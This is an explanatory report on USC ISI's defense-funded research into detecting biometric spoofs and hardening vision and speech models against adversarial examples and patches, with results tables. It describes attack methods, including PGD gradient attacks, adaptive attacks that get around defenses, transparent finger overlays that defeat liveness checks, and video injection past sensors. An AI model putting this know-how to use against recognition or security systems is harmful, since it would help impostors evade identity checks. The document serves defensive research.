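# Adversarial machine learning and biometric security research at USC's Information Sciences Institute

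## What kinds of attack does ISI study, and why do defense and intelligence agencies pay for the work?

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) is a computer research institute of the University of Southern California (USC), with headquarters in Marina del Rey, California, and smaller offices in Boston and in Arlington, Virginia. Its staff work on artificial intelligence, networks, cybersecurity, electronics and spacecraft. From 2017 on, some of them studied how people deceive machine learning systems (programs that learn a task from examples) and how to make this harder. Two US agencies paid for much of this work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the Defense Department. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, does the same for the intelligence agencies.

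The federal government normally funds ISI's work. In 1972, DARPA officials offered to finance a center for emerging technologies if Keith Uncapher, who ran the computer science division at the think tank RAND Corporation, would create it, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Origins*. USC's trustees approved the plan in five days. In 2021, the institute held 56 research grants, spent $71.43 million on research and had over 400 staff, faculty and students, according to USC Viterbi's *USC’s Information Sciences Institute Celebrates 50 Years of Innovation* (2022).

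### Fakes and adversarial examples

A biometric system recognizes people by a bodily trait such as the face, the iris or a fingerprint. In a presentation attack, also called spoofing, someone shows the sensor a fake or altered trait. Ballon's *Stop The Spoofing*, an article for ISI's news site, describes a thief who copies a fingerprint left on a coffee cup and uses the copy to unlock a stolen iPhone. A bona fide sample is a genuine one, given with no attempt to deceive. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the task of distinguishing attacks from bona fide samples.

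The project description in Hochschule Darmstadt's *BATL* separates two reasons people attack biometric systems. An impostor wants to be accepted as a particular other person, while a concealer only wants to avoid being recognized, so the concealer's fake need not look like anyone in particular. Concealment is harder to notice with ordinary recognition software, because the software also returns a failed match for honest people it has no record of.

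An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a visually altered stop sign that a person would still recognize, but that a self-driving car's model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

The method behind such attacks is easiest to see next to ordinary training. A model with parameters $\theta$ computes an output $f_\theta(x)$ from an input $x$, and a loss function $L$ measures how far that output is from the right answer $y$. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

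$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\varepsilon$ caps its size, so that a person notices little or nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and can therefore calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, then adjust all the pixels slightly at once. DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, also describes two weaker attackers. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. A blind attacker can't do even that, and can only build an attack on another model and hope it transfers.

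The fake fingerprint and the altered stop sign fool their systems in different ways. The fingerprint physically resembles a real finger in whatever the sensor measures, so a better sensor may expose it. The altered sign does not look like a speed limit sign, at least to a person. It exploits the particular function the model has learned, so a sharper camera would not obviously help. This difference is separate from whether an attack is physical or digital. Most early research altered digital image files, but DARPA also asked for defenses against physical changes, such as stickers on a street sign, because protecting only the file does not stop them.

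A printed adversarial patch combines features of both kinds of attack. Somebody holds it up to a camera, like a mask, but its pattern comes from the calculation above and need not look like anything. DARPA's *GARD* program page lists APRICOT, a public dataset of photographed patches for testing attacks on object detectors, and PatchZero, a defense from USC, deals specifically with patches. DARPA (2021) also used the term "spoofing" well beyond biometrics, describing machine learning models as open to "spoofing, corruption, and other forms of deception". Another reason to study the subjects together is that a modern fake-fingerprint detector is itself a machine learning model, so in principle an attacker could aim an adversarial example at it.

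### Odin: finding people who hide

IARPA's program on presentation attacks was called Odin. IARPA (2017) announced it on October 19, 2017, though ISI's part had begun that March. An archived program page, IARPA's *Odin*, describes two parts. In Thor, research teams would build technology to detect these attacks. In Loki, a "red team" (testers who play the attacker) would try to defeat Thor's detectors. IARPA planned to issue Loki as a classified solicitation because weaknesses in government systems may be secret. Outsiders therefore have to judge Thor's detectors by the unclassified tests.

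ISI's publicity for the project mentions phones, cash machines, gyms and airports, but IARPA's first concern was people concealing their identities, followed by unauthorized entry to sensitive facilities. In its program summary, *Odin* (2021), IARPA wrote that the government uses biometrics to verify identities and "locate persons of interest", and that fakes can prevent correct identification. The agency wanted detectors for both known and unknown kinds of fake, and it set a target of 97 percent average detection accuracy at a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent.

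At a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent, a checkpoint that screens 10,000 honest travelers stops 20 of them by mistake. If one attacker is in the same crowd, even a detector that never misses an attack would raise about 20 false alarms and only one real one. At a rate of 2 percent, the checkpoint would stop 200 honest travelers, and guards would probably start to wave people through.

Biometric Update's *IARPA launches research program on biometric presentation attack detection* lists four organizations that led Thor teams: Crossmatch, a biometrics company; Michigan State University; SRI International, a research institute; and USC. By 2021 IARPA listed HID Global in Crossmatch's place. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology did the testing, so the teams did not evaluate their own work.

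ISI's project was BATL, for Biometric Authentication with a Timeless Learner, and it ran from March 2017 to February 2021. ISI's partners, by Hochschule Darmstadt's account, were:

- USC's own computer science department
- the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland
- Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany, with the Norwegian University of Science and Technology
- two companies, TREX Enterprises and Northrop Grumman

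ISI's page names the German partner as TU Darmstadt, but this appears to be a mistake, since Hochschule Darmstadt, a different university, describes its own tasks in the project, on fingerprints and irises. The team planned to combine new sensors with learned classifiers for each trait, add a separate detector for unknown attacks, and merge all the outputs into one decision.

BATL's cost is harder to establish than its purpose, because USC Information Sciences Institute's *Biometric Authentication with a Timeless Learner* gives the IARPA contract number but no sum. Among the other Thor teams, SRI International announced a multi-year contract of $12.5 million, and Biometric Update's *Crossmatch wins $5.8M IARPA contract* gives Crossmatch's figure in its title. These figures suggest the scale of a Thor contract, but one is about twice the other, so they don't establish what ISI received. After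 BATL's planned end, USC Today's *USC’s cutting-edge biometrics research receives technology-transfer government contract* (2022) reported further government funding to transfer the technology to several federal agencies. That contract is evidence of the agencies' interest, but it doesn't show that they were using the system.

IARPA was also paying ISI to improve recognition during the same years. USC Information Sciences Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) places BATL in a center for vision, speech and text analysis, alongside GLAIVE, a project under IARPA's Janus program to recognize faces in photos and videos taken in uncontrolled settings. IARPA later launched BRIAR, which ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022) describes as whole-body identification from great heights and long ranges. Better recognition and better detection of disguises both serve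 an agency that wants to find people. One difficulty is that a detector flags a mask regardless of why the person is wearing it. Wael AbdAlmageed, who led BATL, told USC Today that he opposed the use of facial recognition "without very clear and transparent regulations".

### GARD: defenses that outlast the attack they were built for

In DARPA's announcement of its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), program manager Hava Siegelmann said, "We've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities inherent in ML [machine learning] platforms." The call for proposals, dated February 12, 2019, described an arms race in which each new defense prompted an attack that got past it, and a field increasingly pessimistic about whether defense could keep up.

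DARPA wanted an alternative to adversarial training, which it considered the best defense then available. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. In the notation above, the trainer looks for the parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss small even after the attacker has chosen the worst $\delta$ within the cap. This covers every attack that stays within the cap, whatever algorithm produced it. DARPA named two drawbacks: training is slow because each step contains an attack, and the protection holds only for the measure of size that the trainer picked in advance. For example, a model trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel has no guaranteed protection against a patch, which is roughly a large change to a few hundred pixels.

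DARPA therefore set three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for measuring defenses in realistic scenarios. It excluded research devoted solely to stopping specific attacks. DARPA planned three phases over 48 months, starting with still images and then adding audio or video. It again separated builders from testers by not letting any organization win awards for both defenses and evaluation.

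One rule required the defense teams to rely on published attacks rather than invent new ones for their research, which limited what they could learn by themselves. A serious opponent would study the defense and design an attack around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Published methods can be adapted in this way, but the search for new ones was left to people outside the defense teams.

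ISI's project in GARD was LR2 (Learning Robust Representations), which DARPA funded through a cooperative agreement with USC. *Cooperative Agreement HR00112020009*, a copy of federal award data on the commercial site HigherGov, lists a total of $4,859,695 for work from January 30, 2020 to May 16, 2024. DARPA initially committed $880,000 for a twelve-month base period and added the rest in later amendments.

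AbdAlmageed led ISI's work in both programs, and Mohamed Hussein was co-principal investigator in both. Clemson University's *Wael Abd Almageed* shows that AbdAlmageed worked at ISI from 2013 to 2023 and is now a full professor of electrical and computer engineering at Clemson, in South Carolina. An old ISI profile, *Mohamed Hussein*, lists Hussein as a research lead on leave from Alexandria University in Egypt, with an interest in "spoofing attacks, adversarial attacks, and domain shifts". (A domain shift is a change in conditions between training and use.) ISI has since dropped Hussein's name from its research page, and Hussein's current position is uncertain.

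### What ISI calls the subject

ISI's artificial intelligence division lists research on both kinds of attack under machine learning. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research Areas* (2021), a page last modified on June 5, 2025, includes "adversarial machine learning" and "anti-spoofing" in its entry for machine learning and its applications, with BATL and LR2 among the projects. An undated copy of *Research Areas* describes that entry in the same way. The copy must be older than the June 5 version, because the two differ in another entry and the page's record shows no later changes.

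| | Earlier, undated copy | Text as of June 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research area | AI Fairness | AI Robustness and Safety |
| First aim listed | "Detecting and mitigating bias" | "Detecting and addressing performance disparities" |
| First project | Auditing fairness of AI systems | Evaluating AI System Robustness |
| Second project | Improving fairness in data | Improving Data Representativeness |
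| Third project | Adversarial Attacks on Fairness | Security Vulnerabilities in Calibration |

The same four researchers appear under both headings: Fred Morstatter, Kristina Lerman, Jay Pujara and Keith Burghardt. The projects also correspond one to one, so ISI seems to have renamed this work rather than replaced it, though it gives no reason on the page. The new wording is less exact. The earlier copy mentions a study in which software for picking out names in text systematically failed on female names, while the later text has only "different identifiers". "Calibration" is also an odd choice, since in machine learning it usually means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, while the experiments behind the third project concern attacks that make a model treat one group worse than another.

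The National Security Agency (NSA), which currently calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, runs a center for the security of AI systems. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines the field as protecting such systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Corrupted training data makes a system learn the wrong thing, and GARD's teams could choose to work on that problem. Adversarial examples and presentation attacks make a system do the wrong thing, and most of the work under BATL and LR2 addresses these attacks. A system reveals the wrong thing when it leaks private data, a problem ISI worked on in a different DARPA project, on training a shared model without pooling the data. The NSA also includes theft of and damage to the models themselves, which neither Odin nor GARD set out to prevent.

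No ISI unit is called "AI security", and neither version of the research page uses the phrase. In its statement to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a federal advisory group, USC claimed expertise in "privacy and security in AI systems", but its main evidence was DETERLab, a testbed for experiments on network attacks. ISI's networking and cybersecurity division applies AI to security. For example, ISI's *Cybersecurity with Human-AI Collaboration* is about using AI to help analysts defend networks. Anyone looking for ISI's research on the security of AI itself has to search for "robustness", "adversarial" or "anti-spoofing".

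ISI's defense ties became more formal in March 2026, when it obtained Level 2 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (Gruet, *ISI Achieves Critical Cybersecurity Certification, Positioning Institute at Forefront of Defense Research*). This allows it to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. ISI had to implement 110 security controls, including an isolated computing environment and badge-controlled rooms in Arlington, and it hired an outside assessor rather than certify itself. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had begun to require the certificate from contractors who handle such information. By late 2024, Northrop Grumman, ISI's partner in BATL, had announced that it would require the certificate from every subcontractor. The certificate covers how ISI stores and protects its sponsors' data, not whether its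 researchers' models can withstand an attack.

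## How did ISI detect fake faces, fingers and irises, and how well did it work?

An ordinary camera records roughly what a person would see, so a mask good enough to fool a guard may also fool the camera. BATL's sensors also recorded light that people cannot see. Near-infrared light has a slightly longer wavelength than red light, short-wave infrared (SWIR) has a longer wavelength still, and thermal cameras detect the heat that bodies give off. As wavelengths increase beyond the visible range, skin of different colors reflects light more similarly, while many fake materials look less like skin. *Multispectral Biometrics System Framework* (Spinoulas, Hussein and colleagues, 2020) describes the devices that ISI and Idiap built to exploit this difference. The team relied mainly on better data and kept the same classifier across its comparisons.

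### What the devices recorded

For a face capture, a person sits about 62 cm from six cameras. One takes color images, two take near-infrared, one SWIR and one thermal, and the sixth combines color, near-infrared and depth. A controller board switches 240 small lamps on and off at ten wavelengths and triggers most of the cameras in sync with them. The cycle repeats 20 times in 2.16 seconds and produces about 1.3 GB of compressed data. The infrared cameras also take frames with the lamps off, which software subtracts to remove room light. Face-finding software works best on color images, so the team calibrated the cameras with a checkerboard to map the face's position in the color image to all the others. In the tests below, the classifier used only one frame per channel, so most of the data went unused.

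The finger device is a closed box with a slot on top and two cameras inside. Besides ordinary lamps, it has two less common light sources. One, called back-illumination, uses near-infrared lamps above the finger that shine through it toward the camera. Hemoglobin in the blood absorbs this light, so the veins of a real finger appear as dark lines, while an opaque fake blocks the light.

The other light source is a 1310 nm laser. When laser light hits a rough surface, the reflected waves interfere and form a grainy pattern called speckle. The pattern stays the same on a still object, but at this wavelength some of the light enters the skin, where moving blood cells keep changing the pattern. The camera takes 100 frames, and a pattern that changes from frame to frame suggests living tissue.

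Both methods are weak against a thin, transparent fake worn over a real finger. Such a fake leaves the veins visible and lets the laser reach the living skin underneath, as BATL's partners in Darmstadt point out (Kolberg, Grimmer and colleagues, 2020, *Anomaly Detection with Convolutional Autoencoders for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*).

An agency also needs images that it can compare with its existing databases. BATL's face images met this need, failing to match genuine images of the same person from commercial cameras in at most 0.09 percent of comparisons. Standard matching software accepted only 76 to 83 percent of genuine images from the finger device as good enough to enroll, compared with 84 to 98 percent from commercial readers.

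### From patches to one decision

The classifier is a neural network that first gives each small patch of the image a score between 0 (bona fide) and 1 (attack). This suits a field with little data, because one image supplies many patches to learn from. A second, smaller network then looks at how the scores are spread over the image and turns them into one final score. The spread matters because a pair of paper glasses covers only part of a face, and a plain average could drown it out. Training minimizes

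$$\mathcal{L} = B(t,g) + \frac{w}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B(M_i,g)$$

Here $g$ is the right answer (0 or 1), $t$ is the final score, $M_i$ is the score of patch $i$, $N$ is the number of patches, and $B$ is a penalty that grows as a score moves away from the right answer. ISI set the weight $w$ to 10, so the patches count heavily. The formula labels every patch of an attack image as fake, even the bare skin around the paper glasses, and the second network has to correct for this.

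Someone then has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as an attack. The international standard for PAD testing defines two error rates, the share of attacks that pass as bona fide and the share of bona fide samples flagged as attacks. The second is the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. ISI's main measure, which was also Odin's, was the share of attacks detected when the threshold is set to give a 0.2% false alarm rate. ISI also reported the false alarm rate at which the system catches 95% of attacks. A third measure, the area under the curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random bona fide sample, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

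### The same classifier on a second dataset

Spinoulas and colleagues tested the face classifier in two ways. In the pooled test, they mixed data from five collections and split them so that nobody appeared in both the training and the test set. In the cross-dataset test, they trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, which came from another place and largely different people. They gave each version of the classifier three channels to keep the comparison fair. The color version got red, green and blue, and the middle SWIR version got three neighboring wavelengths. The table gives detection rates at a 0.2% false alarm rate.

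| Attack | Color, pooled | Color, cross-dataset | Middle SWIR, pooled | Middle SWIR, cross-dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Plastic mask | 100% | 8.73% | 100% | 98.13% |
| Prosthesis | 100% | 17.57% | 100% | 100% |
| Makeup | 98.58% | 3.34% | 86.94% | 64.29% |

The color camera caught every printed photo in the pooled test but none in the cross-dataset test. The area under the curve also fell from 1.0 to 0.60, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the failure. To catch 95 percent of the photos in the cross-dataset test, the color system would have had to reject 87.5 percent of genuine users.

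Makeup is harder to detect because most of what the camera records is real skin. The longest SWIR wavelengths did best on makeup in the cross-dataset test, at 75.97 percent, which still lets through about one attacker in four.

The cross-dataset test changed several things at once. The training data came mostly from young people of Asian origin, while the test data included more white and Black people and more older people. The lighting and the copy of the device may also have differed. The face dataset was small, which makes it easier for a network to memorize incidental details of its training images. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed. The color cameras also took no frames with the lamps off, so the researchers couldn't subtract the room light from their images. The near-infrared cameras did take such frames, but one near-infrared combination still fell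 from 81.98 to 3.90 percent on makeup. This suggests that the longer wavelengths themselves account for much of the better performance.

Two details of the scoring make these figures less certain than they appear. The fifth collection had 1,568 bona fide face captures, so a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent allows only three false alarms, and the threshold depends on a few unusual bona fide faces. ISI also took the detection rates from the test data's own score curve, whereas a real checkpoint would have to set its threshold before travelers arrived.

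Using more sensors did not always help. Each SWIR combination caught every prosthesis in the cross-dataset test, but averaging the scores from all the sensors caught only 43.33 percent, presumably because the misleading color and near-infrared scores pulled the average down.

### RoPAD: teaching a color-only model to ignore distractions

ISI had also tried to use training alone to make a detector rely less on incidental features of an image. *RoPAD* (Jaiswal, Xia and colleagues, 2019) used ordinary color photos and a technique called unsupervised adversarial invariance. "Adversarial" here means parts of the network compete with each other during training, and no attacker is involved.

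The network turns each image into two lists of numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and uses only $e_1$ to decide whether the image is real or fake. Another part of the network tries to rebuild the image from $e_2$ and a copy of $e_1$ with random entries removed. Because the copy of $e_1$ is unreliable, details such as the person's identity, the pose and the background tend to move into $e_2$. Two more parts learn to predict each list from the other, while the rest of the network learns to make those predictions fail, which keeps the information in the two lists separate. After training, the team keeps only the parts that compute and classify $e_1$, so the finished detector is as fast as a plain one.

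On images from Odin's government testing, the share of missed attacks fell from 28.7 percent for the plain network to 4.2 percent for RoPAD. False alarms rose from 0.5 to 1.0 percent, which is five times Odin's limit. RoPAD also made no errors on three public datasets. However, the government test set held only 94 attacks, and all seven attack types were also in the training set. Jaiswal and colleagues never trained on one dataset and tested on another. This matters because the method removes whatever doesn't help predict the training labels. If most of the fakes in a dataset were photographed under one lamp, the lighting would help predict the labels and would stay in $e_1$.

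### Fingers and irises

Performance dropped less for the fingerprint detectors than for the color face detector in the cross-dataset test, perhaps because the closed box keeps out most of the room light. The best sensor depended on the material. In the framework study, laser speckle detected 97.17 percent of overlays made of glue or PDMS (a type of silicone) in the pooled test and 98.84 percent in the cross-dataset test. Back-illumination detected 14.95 and 2.23 percent. For fakes made from two-part silicone, speckle detected 79.16 percent in the cross-dataset test, while the shorter SWIR wavelengths detected 94.03 percent.

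Extra wavelengths did little to improve the detection of fake irises. Commercial iris cameras already use near-infrared light, and in ISI's tests one of them did almost as well as the best of BATL's channels. Across datasets, the commercial camera detected all the fake eyes and 98.08 percent of one brand of patterned contact lens. The thermal camera also detected all the fake eyes, which are cold, but at most 8 percent of any group of contact lenses, because there is a warm, living eye behind the lens. The comparison is a little unfair to BATL's device because people moved during the capture, which took several seconds, and the blur can hide the fine detail that reveals a lens.

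### Attacks of a type the detector has never seen

Attackers invent new fakes, so testing a detector only on familiar types overstates how well it works. Spinoulas, Mirzaalian and colleagues (2020) tested detection of unfamiliar types in *Multi-Modal Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*. Their campus dataset held 2,615 attack samples of 58 kinds and 3,596 bona fide samples from 355 people. They grouped the attacks by material, transparency and form, then repeatedly trained a detector with one group left out and tested it on that group. When overlays were left out, for instance, the only attacks in the training data were complete fake fingers.

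Most detectors that combined two or more kinds of sensing outperformed those that used only one. Front-lit visible, near-infrared and short-wave infrared images were the most reliable, alone or with others. Transparent overlays were the hardest to detect. When the team trained detectors on the campus data and tested them on data from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the threshold that made the two error rates equal shifted, so a threshold set at one site would not have suited the other.

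An earlier ISI study of laser speckle, *On the Effectiveness of Laser Speckle Contrast Imaging and Deep Neural Networks* (Mirzaalian, Hussein and Abd-Almageed, 2019), left out one of six attack types at a time but kept only 79 bona fide samples for testing. One false alarm among 79 samples is a rate of 1.3 percent, so the test had too little data to measure performance at a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent.

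To avoid the problem of unseen attack types, Kolberg and colleagues, BATL's partners in Darmstadt, trained an autoencoder only on SWIR images of real fingers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. This one rebuilds real fingers well and other things badly, so a large rebuilding error signals an attack. At the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were 2.00 percent across 45 kinds of attack. That is a good result for a detector trained without fakes, but the false alarm rate is ten times what Odin allowed.

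*Detection and Continual Learning of Novel Face Presentation Attacks* (Rostami, Spinoulas and colleagues, 2021) proposes a fake-face detector that learns about new attacks while in use. Inside a trained network, genuine samples form one cluster and known attacks another. The method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each cluster, generates artificial points around the edges, and retrains the last layers to classify those points as "unfamiliar". When the system later classifies an input as unfamiliar, it treats the input as a new attack and retrains on it, along with stored older examples to preserve earlier learning. The risk is that an honest person who looks unlike anyone in the training data could also be classified as unfamiliar, and the system would then learn to reject similar people.

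### The government's tests

The best evidence that someone other than ISI produced comes from the Johns Hopkins laboratory's tests for Odin. According to Bhagi, in *Sensors and Sensibility*, an article on ISI's news site from June 2020, BATL's systems faced about 700 participants over three weeks and reached these accuracies:

- face: 100 percent
- iris: 99.36 percent
- fingerprint: 99.08 percent

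The best face module came from Idiap, not from ISI itself.

These figures may not be comparable with Odin's target of 97 percent detection at 0.2 percent false alarms, because Bhagi doesn't define "accuracy", which usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. The fingerprint data that ISI later published from the Johns Hopkins site had 10,359 bona fide samples and 1,085 attacks. With that mix, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 90.5 percent accurate. A detector with 99.08 percent accuracy would make about 105 errors, and if all of them were missed attacks, it would have caught only about 90 percent of the attacks. The face result is less ambiguous, because a system that makes no errors meets the target however accuracy is defined. IARPA wrote in 2021 that Odin's methods had "met or exceeded research goals", but gave no results by team.

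It is also unclear how many of the attack types were new to the detectors. The government planned to give the teams unclassified attack methods to test on (Identity Week's *IARPA seeks info on biometric attack detection tech*). Stergios Papadakis of the Johns Hopkins laboratory said that all the attacks in the tests came from open sources such as journals, hacker sites and YouTube (Biometric Update's *Substantial improvements to biometric spoof attack detection possible in short term*). In the fingerprint data, 249 of the 1,085 attack samples from Johns Hopkins belonged to two categories missing from ISI's campus collection, and the rest were of kinds that ISI had also made. So the test probably included some unfamiliar fakes, but mostly familiar ones. The November 2019 round, which appears to be the one BATL took part in, used 977 fake items and 244,789 trials. Papadakis also warned that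 people who wear makeup for ordinary reasons can set off false alarms.

How well an iris detector performs depends heavily on the test conditions. In an open competition in 2020, the best entry missed 59.10 percent of attacks, weighted across five types, at a false alarm rate of 0.46 percent (*Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2020)). The organizers had supplied no training data and had added new types of attack, according to Biometric Update's *Competition results show iris biometric liveness detection a work in progress*. BATL's team had years of data from its own cameras. Its task was more predictable, so the two results don't show that its classifier was better.

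### Explaining a decision in words

*Explaining Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Natural Language* (Mirzaalian, Hussein and colleagues, 2021) added a small language model to an already trained fake-face detector to explain its verdicts. A guard who has to stop a traveler would want such an explanation. Five people each wrote a sentence about each of 924 attack images, and the language model learned to produce similar sentences from the detector's internal numbers and its verdict. One output described "a shiny plastic mask with green eye shadows".

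The best version averaged 0.84 on a scale where 1 means that all the words match a human description, with 1.00 on printed photos and 0.60 on makeup. An earlier version scored 0.73 with the detector's verdict as an input and 0.46 without it, so much of the sentence followed from the type of attack the detector had already picked. When the detector gave one attack a score of only 0.23, the sentence read "it is bona fide". The annotators had described what they saw in the pictures, and nobody checked whether the detector relied on the same features. A sentence about green eye shadow may therefore help the guard look in the right place, but it doesn't show how the detector reached its decision.

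### Ordinary cameras and injected video

Most systems that check faces today have no SWIR camera. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software-only detectors and found that none caught every type of attack, though a combination of four of the best made fewer errors (Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*). A 2026 test for the Department of Homeland Security also found that commercial products for remote identity checks varied widely in effectiveness (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). BATL's approach could therefore be useful at a border or a secure door, where an agency can choose the hardware, but it doesn't help a bank whose customers take selfies on their own phones.

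Better sensors also can't stop an attacker who bypasses them. Busch (2020), in *Biometric Attack Detection*, distinguishes attacks on the capture device, which PAD addresses, from attacks on the link that carries the data onward. An attacker who controls that link can feed in a recorded or computer-generated video without putting a mask in front of the camera. BATL's prototypes sent their images to a computer over USB and network cables, so those connections would need separate protection. The attacker would have more work to do, because the SWIR and thermal images would have to be convincing as well as the color ones, but the imaging hardware could not detect the substitution.

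## How well do ISI's defenses protect vision and speech models?

BATL could add sensors to make fakes easier to detect, but defenses against adversarial examples usually have to work with the same picture or recording that the model receives. ISI and its USC partners therefore either trained the model differently or cleaned up its input first. Results for either approach mean little unless the defense was tested against a strong attack.

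The standard test attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small step many times:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel or sound sample, and the attacker moves each value a distance $\alpha$ in that direction. "Proj" then limits the total change to each value to at most $\varepsilon$. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step and often misses the most harmful change.

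Adversarial training runs such an attack inside the training loop and repeats it each time the model's parameters change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

In practice, how well adversarial training works depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, compared networks that recognize people by voice. A network trained on FGSM attacks identified the speaker in 57.04 percent of recordings under FGSM, but in only 9.59 percent under 40 steps of PGD. Under the same 40 steps, a network trained on ten-step PGD attacks identified the speaker in 75.55 percent of recordings, and one with ordinary training identified none.

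An attacker can ignore a defense that cleans up the input, or account for it with an adaptive attack, which calculates the gradient through both the defense and the model. This is harder when the defense makes a yes-or-no decision, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the decision. The gradient is then zero, and the attacker can't tell how to change the input, although a harmful input may still exist.

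*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way around this, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward but substitutes a smooth function for the hard decision when calculating the gradient. If the defense adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs.

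### PatchZero: find the patch and paint over it

In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe a defense against adversarial patches. They worked in Ram Nevatia's group at USC and list USC rather than ISI as their affiliation, but they credit LR2 with part of their funding. The defense starts from the premise that a patch powerful enough to mislead a model tends to have a busy texture unlike the rest of a photograph.

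A patch detector, itself a neural network, first estimates for every pixel the probability that nobody has tampered with it. Pixels that score below 0.5 count as part of a patch. The software widens the marked area by a few pixels, because the detector sometimes misses the border, and replaces everything inside it with the dataset's mean pixel value. The classifier then reads the repaired image and needs no retraining. In symbols:

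$$X' = X \odot M + \bar{X} \odot \neg M$$

$X$ is the incoming image, $\bar{X}$ is the mean value, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is 1 where a pixel looks genuine and 0 where it looks like part of a patch, and $\neg M$ is the reverse. Suppose four neighboring gray pixels have the values 120, 250, 5 and 90, the detector marks the middle two, and the mean is 115:

$$(120, 250, 5, 90) \odot (1,0,0,1) + (115,115,115,115) \odot (0,1,1,0) = (120, 115, 115, 90)$$

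The outer pixels stay the same and the middle two turn neutral gray. The classifier's software subtracts the mean from its input, which turns the gray pixels into zeros and gives the method its name.

The team trained the detector in two stages. First, they made patches that attack only the classifier and trained the detector to find them in an equal mix of attacked and clean images. An attacker who knows about the detector would also try to fool it, so the second stage uses adaptive attacks. To calculate the gradient, the team replaced the detector's hard cutoff at 0.5 with a smooth S-shaped curve, as in BPDA. They made new patches at every training step, so the attacks and the detector developed together. Starting with this stage would not work well, because an untrained detector produces more or less random gradients and would learn little from the resulting attacks.

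The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with rectangular patches covering 2 percent of the image at random positions. "Masked" attacks confine their changes to the patch. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

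| | No attack | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD | Masked Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 81.62 | 14.35 | 9.40 | 49.57 |
| PatchGuard | 60.40 | 49.41 | 48.91 | 56.95 |
| PatchCleanser | 80.54 | 64.30 | 63.57 | 73.12 |
| PatchZero | 81.47 | 75.60 | 76.80 | 74.24 |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 81.48 | 55.46 | 70.02 | not reported |
| Perfect knowledge of the patch | 81.60 | 81.42 | 81.34 | 81.37 |

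The last row shows that painting over the right 2 percent of an image barely lowers accuracy, so nearly all of PatchZero's accuracy loss comes from the detector. Adapting the PGD attack to the detector lowered accuracy by another 20 points, to 55.46 percent. That is still about four times the accuracy without a defense, but the system gets almost half of the images wrong.

Xu and colleagues did not test PatchGuard and PatchCleanser against adaptive attacks, which they say are hard to construct for these defenses. PatchZero's lead in the table therefore applies only to attacks that don't take the defense into account. PatchGuard and PatchCleanser are certified defenses, meaning that for some images they come with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer. This proof covers adaptive attacks too, and PatchZero has no such proof. But both certified defenses require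 the patch size in advance, and PatchCleanser took 758 minutes to process ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, compared with 12 minutes for PatchZero.

Preparing a detector for adaptive attacks also made it less effective against ordinary PGD patches. A detector trained only on ordinary patches kept accuracy at 81.07 percent under that attack, about five points higher than the detector trained in both stages.

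The results on other tasks follow the same pattern. On RESISC-45, a set of remote sensing images, patches covering 9 percent of the image cut accuracy from 92.9 to 3.0 percent. PatchZero kept it at 87.5 percent, or 81.2 percent under an adaptive attack. Adversarial training of the classifier reached 71.8 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images to 83.9 percent, while PatchZero left clean accuracy unchanged. PatchZero is therefore a better option against patches than adversarial training of the classifier, the method DARPA wanted to replace. It still depends on adversarial training, but of the detector instead of the classifier.

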